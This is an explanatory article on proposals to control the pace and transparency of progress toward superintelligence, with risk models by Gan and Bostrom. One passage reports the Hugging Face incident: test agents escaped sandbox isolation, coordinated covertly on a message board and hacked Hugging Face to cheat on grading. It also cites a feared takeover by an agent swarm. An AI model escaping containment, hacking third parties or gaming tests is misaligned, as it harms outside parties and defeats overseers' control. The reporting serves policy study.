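# Controlling the pace and transparency of a transition to superintelligence

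## What controlling pace and transparency means, and how it became a live question

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It does not exist yet, but several companies are trying to build it, and since the summer of 2026 some of the people who run them have argued that the work is going too fast. Proposals to control the transition deal with its pace and its transparency. Pace is the speed at which developers make AI systems more capable. Transparency is what overseers, rivals or the public can see of a developer's models, research and risks. The two are hard to separate in practice, because nobody can enforce a limit on a company's pace without some way of seeing what the company is doing.

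An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers set by training on data rather than by a programmer. The frontier means the most capable models at a given time, including unreleased ones, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. People in the field usually measure it in chip-hours or operations.

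Most of the current worry about speed comes from recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build better ones that then speed up the next round. If the rounds keep getting shorter, the world could pass quickly through takeoff, researchers' term for the period when AI goes from automating much of AI research to surpassing top experts in every field.

### How much AI research AI already does

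The companies have begun to publish figures on this, though they measure different things. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) how often its agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) finish the research tasks that staff give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may come from staff getting better at choosing what to delegate. Results varied widely by task. Agents did well on 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs for inference, the running of finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run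 checks* (2026).

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a broader measure, the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude leads, weighted by human working time. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a human supervises. Claude's share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude supplies some of the ratings behind the measure, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

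The only estimate from outside the companies comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the speed-up. This was not a controlled experiment. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check the reasoning.

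It seems safe to conclude that AI now speeds up AI research at the leading companies, but it is much less clear whether the effect compounds. In the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck and compute is a further limit. People at OpenAI still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. But the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it conceded that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to full recursive self-improvement.

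### Prohibiting, pausing, pacing and preparing

Public debate tends to run together four proposals that ask for quite different things.

A prohibition bars everyone from building superintelligence until certain conditions hold, though work on less capable systems could continue. A pause temporarily halts all increases in frontier capability. Pacing deliberately delays when developers reach a given capability, while letting them keep training models, but more slowly or with more checks. Preparing the means to slow down leaves the current pace unchanged while companies and governments work out the measurements, inspection methods and agreements they would need if they later decided to pace or pause.

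People who hold one of these positions often reject another. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi strongly supports preparing, but until July 2026 opposed forcing companies to slow down, arguing partly that the available tools were bad. An argument that a pause would be premature or unworkable does not count against preparing, and may even support it, since poor tools are a reason to build better ones.

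Halting work on one model also doesn't necessarily slow the company down. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. But researchers moved to other models, and the increase there offset about 85% of the decline, by OpenAI's own figures, so total use hardly changed. One week at one company is weak evidence, but it illustrates why many proposals target compute or the frontier as a whole.

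### Three things that go by the name of transparency

The transparency most relevant to pacing is developers' openness with regulators, outside evaluators and the public. Anthropic proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well staff can oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. OpenAI wants the law to require it and its competitors to publicly track progress towards recursive self-improvement.

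A company could meet all such duties and still not understand its own models, because making a model's workings transparent to its developers is a technical problem that no disclosure rule solves. Developers cannot simply read a model's aims off its weights, so they rely heavily on tests and on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. A Google DeepMind employee who signs as Xerxes wrote, in a comment that thezvi collected, that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

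Openness is a separate concept, meaning the free release of AI science, code or model weights for anyone to use. Once a developer has published weights, it cannot recall them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", Semafor reported in July 2026. Open release is the most direct way to spread it further, but it also gives methods to every developer behind the leaders at once.

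Some kinds of transparency can therefore make pace harder to control. Anthropic justified its redactions to METR's assessment as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is convenient for a company, but it may also be true. Either way, calling for more transparency settles little without specifying who should see what.

### From the 2023 letter to the Hugging Face incident

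In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The leading developers carried on. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says safety researchers could not yet learn much from the models of 2023, and compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

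In October 2025 the institute went much further. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports doing so. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures of the left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Polling released with the letter found that about two in three US adults supported its position. The policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the letter gave no details on how to carry out a moratorium, which they said would be hard. The blogger Scott Alexander, among others, replied that a statement of consensus is what motivates people to work out the details.

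An accident in July 2026 shifted opinion inside the companies. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, with reduced safeguards, could break into software. The tests ran on virtual computers that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from the internet. Agents got around the isolation, exchanged messages on a makeshift message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and code for other developers, to look for answers to the test. Nobody had directed them to do this. METR's investigation, summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

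The harm was small. The agents obtained limited private data, and the episode did not affect OpenAI's customers. OpenAI's poor view of what its agents were doing is more troubling. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published by OpenAI, says that one of the company's teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. OpenAI linked its own models to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. Most of the agents had already found the right answers by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly reasoned that the grading software would also check their method. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it was the first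 security incident that he had "felt very viscerally".

### The calls of July and September 2026

A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, employees of the frontier companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people signed within a day or so, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories warned of a real risk that capabilities will accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Their one request was for the US government to back international work on the technology and governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

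This is a request to prepare. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now, and they named no speed limit and no event that should trigger one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, talked to many of them and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, "They don't want a pause." They want the option to pause, and they want someone other than the companies to check that everybody complies. Their reason is competition, which puts each company and each country under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, where two parties would both gain by cooperating but each does better by defecting.

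The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, also signed and said that it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing down. The signatures don't show agreement across the workforce, though. By a count that thezvi reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signatories on the first evening made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

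The careful wording that attracted so many signatures also drew criticism. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the statement far too soft. He thought "emerging risks" could mean either today's security lapses or the replacement of humanity, and that "security measures" suggested ordinary precautions would hold against a superintelligent machine. thezvi agrees that the text is ambiguous on purpose, but defends the ambiguity as necessary for a broad coalition. Zuckerberg objected from the opposite direction, saying he was surprised that the discussion was so full of doom.

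By September some leaders wanted more than preparation. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. On 12 September Amodei published his essay, which gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents (agents that pursue ends their developers did not intend) will do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months by hijacking computers on a vast scale.

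Amodei was explicit that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps, which he does not think need to happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
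- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Altman and Elon Musk, the owner of the AI company xAI, said publicly that they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, while President Trump complained of "very negative forces" stirring up fears. Altman and Musk supported the aim more than any particular sacrifice. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access, and Altman said he would do something similar. Neither commitment slows a company down, although Amodei regards such access as the key to verifying any later promise to do so.

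In November he followed the essay with five principles for legislation, and the companies' scientists have since turned to what a limit would measure. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. On 4 December his counterpart at Anthropic replied with Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which presents the company's own data and discusses the drawbacks of using text prediction as a measure.

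The heads of several frontier companies now say they want to go slower, but none has agreed with the others on how much. They could all be wrong, either by overestimating the danger or by underestimating how much delay would hurt people who stand to gain from better AI. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, signed the July statement with the warning that "a bad implementation can make things worse." It is still an open question whether a safe passage to superintelligence requires deliberate control over pace and transparency and, if it does, whether companies and governments can achieve that control without doing more harm than they mean to prevent.

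## What extra time can buy, and when it is wasted

The case for slowing down is that developers must finish certain safety work before building each more capable model, and this work takes time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) breaks the problem into three factors: safety progress, the ability to build the next level of capability without disaster; risk evaluation, the ability to measure and forecast how dangerous a given step would be; and capability restraint, the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

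Restraint matters because safety progress may be too slow at some stage, and a failure at any stage could be permanent. AI may well do most of the research on alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Carlsmith hopes it will, since human researchers are too few and too slow, but automated researchers also need time.

Some opponents of restraint accept that humanity could lose control of AI in realistic scenarios. Carlsmith replies that in scenarios where only restraint would save us, their plan amounts to dying. This is a fair reply to someone who rejects restraint altogether, but it is much weaker against someone who doubts that a particular delay would help. The value of a delay depends entirely on what people learn or build during it, and nobody has measured how much safety a month of research yields.

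### A model of takeoff

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts the argument into equations. Gan models the takeoff period from the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Time t is the number of months since the first milestone, and T is the date of the second.

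Compute grows exponentially:

K(t) = K₀ · exp(Gt)

K(t) is the developer's compute at time t, K₀ is its compute at the start, and G is the monthly growth rate. The expression exp(z) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. In the example below, compute doubles every six months, so G is about 0.116. The developer divides its compute into a share x for capability research, a share s for safety research and a share i for customers, which add up to one. At full speed, x, s and i are 50, 5 and 45 percent.

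The model scores capability, F, at 0 for the Automated Coder and at 1 for the AI that ends the takeoff. Capability rises at the speed

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

Here xK is the compute that goes into capability research, and the exponent ε measures how strongly research speed responds to it. With ε at one half, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed. The function φ(F) is the research productivity of a model with capability F, and it represents recursive self-improvement. Gan sets φ(F) = θ · exp(ρF), choosing ρ so that research is ten times faster at the end than at the start for the same compute, and θ so that the takeoff has the right length. The productivity gain and the growth in compute together speed up research 28-fold over an 18-month takeoff. Capability rises slowly for a year, reaches the halfway point at about month 15, and covers the rest in three months.

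Safety knowledge, S, accumulates at the rate

dS/dt = σ(F) · y(s)

The safety yield σ(F) is the knowledge that a month of research adds when safety gets its usual 5 percent of compute. For any share s, Gan multiplies this yield by y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 · √(s/0.05), which equals 1 at 5 percent. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns by studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so putting all compute into safety, 20 times the usual share, would speed up learning only 2.74 times.

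The last piece is the hazard, λ, the monthly rate at which humans irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they have not lost it yet:

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · exp(−S)

h(F) is state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of capability F in the world. A model in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. k(F) is step hazard, the danger per unit of capability gained. Training a stronger model is risky because nobody yet knows its properties. Multiplying k(F) by the speed dF/dt converts it to a monthly rate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction between state and step hazards in 2014. Knowledge multiplies both hazards by exp(−S), so adding 0.69 to S halves them.

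Adding up λ over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − exp(−H). The conversion is needed because hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added across months.

In these equations, slowing down spreads the same gain in capability over more months. Total step hazard, before counting safety knowledge, stays the same because it depends on how far capability moves, but total state hazard grows because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. If safety research produced no new knowledge, a permanent cut in research speed would therefore raise the risk. In Gan's example, cutting the research share from 50 to 7.7 percent stretches takeoff from 18 months to 30 and adds 5.4 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe.

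### A year's pause in numbers

Suppose takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The cumulative hazard is −ln(0.25), or 1.39. Now suppose the developer stops capability research for the first 12 months, keeps safety research at its usual share, and then follows the original path. Suppose also its compute does not grow while it waits.

Each month of the pause adds 0.086 to S, which cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent. After 12 months S has risen by 1.03, so the later hazard is multiplied by exp(−1.03), or 0.36. It falls from 1.39 to 0.49, which leaves a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. The initial model still exists during the pause and adds some hazard, but this starts at only 0.00235 a month and falls as knowledge grows, so it adds 0.018 over the year. The total hazard is 0.51, which gives a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

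All of these inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the 40 percent come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that offered the numbers "for the sake of example" and called itself highly uncertain. Its 40 percent described a regime in which outside assessors limit each company's risk while the United States stays ahead of China, not a year's pause. Gan treated the two as equivalent and chose the safety yield that makes the pause end at 40 percent. Because the fall from 75 to 40 percent was an input to the model, it isn't evidence that a year of research would cut the risk by that much.

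The even split between state and step hazard is also an assumption, as is the placing of three quarters of the hazard in the second half of the capability range. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which uses the same model, lists both as assumed.

The model can show how the answer changes with the inputs. Many people would start from a lower risk. Gan mentions a 2022 Samotsvety Forecasting estimate of a 25 percent chance of AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If a year's pause cut the hazard in the same proportion, a 25 percent risk would fall to about 10 percent, and a 5 percent risk to about 2 percent.

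The safety yield matters more. To test it, Gan varied the yield in a pause that also moves the idle research compute into safety. This version lets compute keep growing and lets the developer resume with its full research share. The risk at full speed stays at 75 percent in every case, and the pause reduces it to:

| Assumption about safety research | Risk after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| Yield as fitted | 20 percent |
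| Half the fitted yield | 40 percent |
| A quarter of the fitted yield | 54 percent |
| Half of the knowledge fades as models grow stronger | 33 percent |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | 26 percent |

The pause reduces the risk in every row and in the five other versions Gan tried. These results are less reassuring than they look because each pause starts at the best possible moment and the early models are assumed to pose only a tiny danger.

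### What the time is for

How developers use a pause can matter as much as how long it lasts. In the example above, the paused developer did safety research at its usual rate, and the risk fell to 40 percent. If it gave all its compute to customers instead, it would learn at half speed, and the risk would be about 57 percent under the same equations. If it moved its research compute into safety, it would learn 2.16 times as fast, and the risk would fall to 15 percent.

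Developers can also reduce risk somewhat without delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers diverting extra compute from customers to safety research while every capability still arrives on its original date. With most of the effort early in takeoff, this cuts a 75 percent risk to 51 percent, or a 25 percent risk to 14 percent. Someone who thinks delay is impossible could still support this. It reduces risk much less than a well-used pause, though, because safety compute has diminishing returns.

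Those diminishing returns also set a minimum time for safety work. Without any safety knowledge, the final model in Gan's scenario has a state hazard of 2.82 a month. To bring that down to about 0.05 a month, researchers have to halve it 5.8 times. With every chip devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months, whatever order the developer does it in. The assumed yield is little more than a guess, and if the true yield is half as large, the minimum rises to 34 months.

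How long a delay needs to be also depends on who does the work. Carlsmith wants to use the time mainly for alignment research by AI models. A limit on development would have to leave researchers enough compute and access to fairly capable models, which makes it harder to design than a plain halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think humans at their current level of intelligence cannot solve alignment, and would use the time to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects enhancing biological brains to take more than a decade, because people would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced humans and then wait for them to do the research. Copying human brains in software could eventually be faster, but Carlsmith thinks working copies are still quite far off.

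So two people who agree on the danger can want delays that differ by decades. Carlsmith expects the first few years to help the most, because researchers would solve the easier problems first. That seems plausible, though it is a guess about unsolved problems. If the easier problems turn out not to be the ones that matter, a few years would help much less than the model implies.

### When a pause does the most good

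In the simplest version of Gan's model, where the developer resumes exactly the path it left, one formula gives the value of a short pause:

value of a month = m · A − w

A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, m is the safety knowledge gained from a month of the pause, and w is the monthly hazard of staying with the current model. The first term is how much the month reduces the hazard ahead, and the second is the hazard it adds.

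At the start of takeoff, A is 1.39 and w is close to zero, so a month's pause at the usual safety share reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117. The formula implies that an early pause would reduce hazard even if safety research were only a fiftieth as productive as assumed. By month 15, a pause helps only if research is more than half as productive as assumed. From month 15.9, it increases hazard even at the assumed productivity, because the current model is by then dangerous to have around and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

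This makes it risky to wait for clear evidence of danger before acting. On the full-speed path, the hazard reaches about 5 percent a month shortly after month 13, which leaves less than three months in which pausing at the usual safety share still helps. A government that started designing inspection methods then would probably finish too late. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion without the model and argues for "building the brakes" before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

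Pausing too early can also waste time. Amodei's objection to the pause proposed in 2023 amounts to saying that m was close to zero, because models that could not yet act coherently as agents gave researchers little misbehaviour to study. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but does not say by how much. Gan's result in favour of early pauses does not contradict this, because Gan's model starts with an AI that already automates software engineering.

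The objection is reasonable for technical research, but it doesn't apply to other work people could have done in that time, such as working out how to inspect data centres or measure progress. Three years later, the employees who signed the July 2026 statement were still asking for tools to do these things.

Sources disagree about when extra time is most valuable during takeoff. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late, when going too fast is riskier and smarter AI models can help with alignment and governance. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by the research group AI Impacts, also argues that time is worth more "near the end", because researchers will then have stronger models and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones look like. The basic version of Gan's model leaves out this difference and gives a month of safety research the same yield throughout.

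Gan therefore reran the comparison with two changes. In one, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff. In the other, half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies at the end. The developer pauses for 12 months, moves research compute into safety, and then follows its original path a year late.

| Yield at the end, relative to the start | Knowledge that carries over | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
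|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31 percent | 31 percent |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30 percent | 27 percent |

Better research tools justify waiting only if early knowledge also fades, and even then waiting gains just three percentage points. Starting too late loses far more, at least if the danger rises as steeply as Gan assumes. If takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the gain in the last row grows to about six points.

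A late pause looks harmful in the model because the dangerous AI stays in use while everyone waits. The model omits an important option, withdrawing that AI. The AI Futures Project points out that a company would want to do this, as well as slow down, if it caught its AI trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. Withdrawal should remove much of the state hazard, and with it much of the case against pausing late. But the company would also lose the AI that was supposed to help with safety research, unless it could still study it under tight restrictions.

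A single, well-timed pause is therefore a poor plan to rely on. Carlsmith prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, with standards that developers can meet and a new decision each time about whether further delay is worth its downsides. This approach depends less on guessing the right month in advance, but it requires much better risk evaluation than exists now.

### Whether progress jumps back afterwards

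A common objection to a pause, even among people who worry about AI, is that it creates an overhang. Chips and methods accumulate during the pause, so progress jumps when it ends, and the same dangerous models arrive a little later and all at once.

Compute and better methods could build up substantially during a pause. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If both trends continued through a year's pause, developers would end it with the equivalent of about 11 times the compute they had at the start. That figure is probably too high for an effective pause, since less research and fewer experiments should slow the improvement of methods, although automated research speeds it up.

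AI Impacts examined the objection for a cap on training compute, the policy most likely to produce an overhang. It concluded that faster progress follows only if developers escape the cap suddenly, by evasion or because the government drops it, and can then catch up to roughly where they would have been without it. A policy that slows the spread of ideas or makes compute more expensive does not raise the same problem.

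After a pause, developers probably would not fully catch up to where they would have been without it. At one extreme, they would return to the earlier curve of progress as soon as the pause ended. At the other, they would resume at their old speed from where they stopped. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where. Developers learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one, and better models speed up further progress by bringing in revenue, investment, talent and data, and by helping with research. A paused industry loses some of this learning and feedback. But catching up would be easier if chips were ready for use and models could already do research.

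Gan's model gives some idea of what a sudden release would do, at least for chips. If the developer pauses for 12 months at the start, it resumes with four times the compute it would otherwise have had at that stage. If it then puts its full share of half that compute into research, it finishes takeoff only 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause. If it resumes gradually, with an eighth of its compute in research, it finishes the full 12 months later.

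The difference in risk between a sudden and a gradual release is smaller than the objection suggests. If research compute moves into safety during the pause, the risk is 20 percent with a sudden release and 15 percent with a gradual one, compared with 75 percent with no pause. The sprint leaves fewer months for learning, but the developer keeps what it learned during the pause. An overhang therefore does not cancel the benefit of pausing, as long as the pause produced knowledge that still applies to stronger models.

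In the model, a sudden release is even the better choice when safety research produces no new knowledge. In that case a pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the developer later moves through the dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, and one that begins in month 15 raises it by 7.7 points.

Relying on the early-pause result would be unwise, because it depends on Gan's assumption that step hazard per month rises in proportion to speed, which makes a given gain in capability equally dangerous at any pace. Gan says that faster catch-up could add risk if this is wrong. If the monthly hazard rose with the square of the speed, for instance, making the same gain twice as fast would double its total step hazard. There are good reasons to suspect that a faster gain is more dangerous. Evaluators have less time to notice a problem when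 models change quickly, and AI Impacts argues that smoother progress helps governments, auditors and the public to prepare. Carlsmith also lists overhangs among the ways that restraint could do harm, because built-up progress could arrive suddenly in a society that has not adapted to it.

The practical answer is to plan how the pause will end along with the pause itself. AI Impacts recommends safety audits of training runs or a gradually rising limit over a limit that simply expires. In Gan's example, keeping the risk lower would require limiting research compute for the 18 months after the pause as well. No government can guarantee that, because a court could strike the policy down, a new administration could repeal it, or a "Sputnik moment" abroad could persuade the country to drop it suddenly. AI Impacts considers a sudden end of this kind plausible but far from inevitable.

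## What delay costs

Gan's model measures only how a pause changes the risk of catastrophe. But about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and a superintelligence that worked as its developers intended might be able to cure much of what kills them. If so, each year of delay could mean up to 62 million preventable deaths.

Bostrom works out this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper shocked some readers because he had long been a leading voice on the risk of human extinction. He thinks developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like dangerous surgery for a patient with a fatal heart condition. He takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, whereas an impersonal perspective would also count everyone who might live later.

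### Launching now or never

The average person alive today has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

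Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching now gives an expected (1 − x) · 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 0.97

With a 90 percent chance of immediate death, for instance, remaining life expectancy is still 140 years, three and a half times what people have now. This result depends on how many years superintelligence would add. If it raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

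This is an argument against giving up superintelligence permanently, which few people propose. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban with no time limit, seem to favour building it eventually.

### Choosing a date

Bostrom therefore lets the launch wait while safety research reduces the risk. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks at a steady rate r, so after t years it is p₀ · exp(−rt). Expected years of life are

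E(t) = [1 − exp(−m₀t)]/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) · [1 − p₀ · exp(−rt)]/m₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the share of people who survive until then by the chance of success and by 1,400 years. E(t) is highest when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If the risk today is 50 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, then r is 0.105 and p* is 18.6 percent. The risk falls to that level after 9.4 years. About 21 percent of people die during the wait, but waiting raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best wait is eight months. At 5 percent, it is best to launch at once.

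Waiting another year is worthwhile, roughly, if it cuts the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year but would have survived a launch. The best wait is therefore short when research reduces the risk either very quickly or very slowly. If research halves the risk each year, the best wait in the 50 percent example is 3.9 years, because the work is soon done. If it removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile.

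The model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is less than a third of that, or about 0.75 percent of the population a year. The actual rate is lower because most people have little chance of dying until they are old. If the death rate stayed at 0.75 percent, the best wait in the 50 percent example would be about 20 years. The right wait is somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

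### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three refinements. He applies a discount rate of 3 percent a year, for people who care less about the distant future of their own lives. He assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. He also gives extra years diminishing value, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. For this he uses a standard formula in which the value of x years is proportional to x^0.74, whose exponent comes from research on how people value their health.

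Each row below adds one refinement to the row before. The waits come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from the paper's formulas.

| Version of the model | Best wait: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Best wait: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Best wait: 50% risk, falling 1% a year | Highest acceptable risk, now or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | None | 97% |
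| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 44% |
| With life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | None | 72% |
| With diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 61% |

The discount rate makes the most difference. It reduces the 1,400 expected years to the equivalent of 33, and the 40 years people already have to 18, so the ratio between them falls from 35 to less than two. The 97 percent figure depends on people valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year.

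A better life after launch strengthens the case against waiting, but only to a limited extent. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, waiting is still the best choice whenever the risk is above 34 percent, however good that life would be, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

### Priority to the worse off

People's interests conflict in ways these averages don't show. Someone with terminal cancer cannot wait for a safer launch the way a healthy 20-year-old can. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, so they should generally prefer an earlier date. Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view justifies launching sooner than the averages suggest.

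The opposite follows if a life is full at about 70 and further years add little. The young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch, while the old would gain little from a successful one. Bostrom rejects this view because people may dislike the idea of extra years only while old age brings illness and loneliness. Even now, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

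The prioritarian argument assumes that the poor would receive the new treatments. Bostrom notes that the leading country's citizens might benefit more than others, but leaves the question out of his analysis. If superintelligence extended only the lives of the rich, the poor would have much less reason to accept the risk.

### Moving quickly, then pausing

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. In his scenarios, research then reduces the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the following year, before slowing further. The risk falls by almost half over those 16 months.

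The best plan is then often a short pause just before launch. If such a system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then, an initial risk of 20 percent justifies a pause of about nine months, and an initial risk of 50 percent justifies 16 months. If developers could also speed up, the best plan at 50 percent would be to skip the five years and still pause for 16 months, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would then be 26 percent instead of 20, so people now alive would accept six more percentage points of extinction risk to launch five years sooner.

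Gan found that earlier months of a pause are worth more than later ones, but cites Bostrom for the case in which better AI models make later research more productive. In Gan's model, a dangerous AI can do harm throughout the pause, while the main version of Bostrom's model includes no such danger before launch. The attack on Hugging Face took place during a test, which makes it hard to assume that a system is harmless until somebody decides to launch it.

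Bostrom considers that the world might become more dangerous around that time, for example because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons. That would favour shorter pauses. A medical breakthrough would instead lengthen the best pause. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause at an initial risk of 50 percent would grow from 16 months to more than six years. People who want a long delay therefore have a reason to invest in research on ageing that does not depend on superintelligence.

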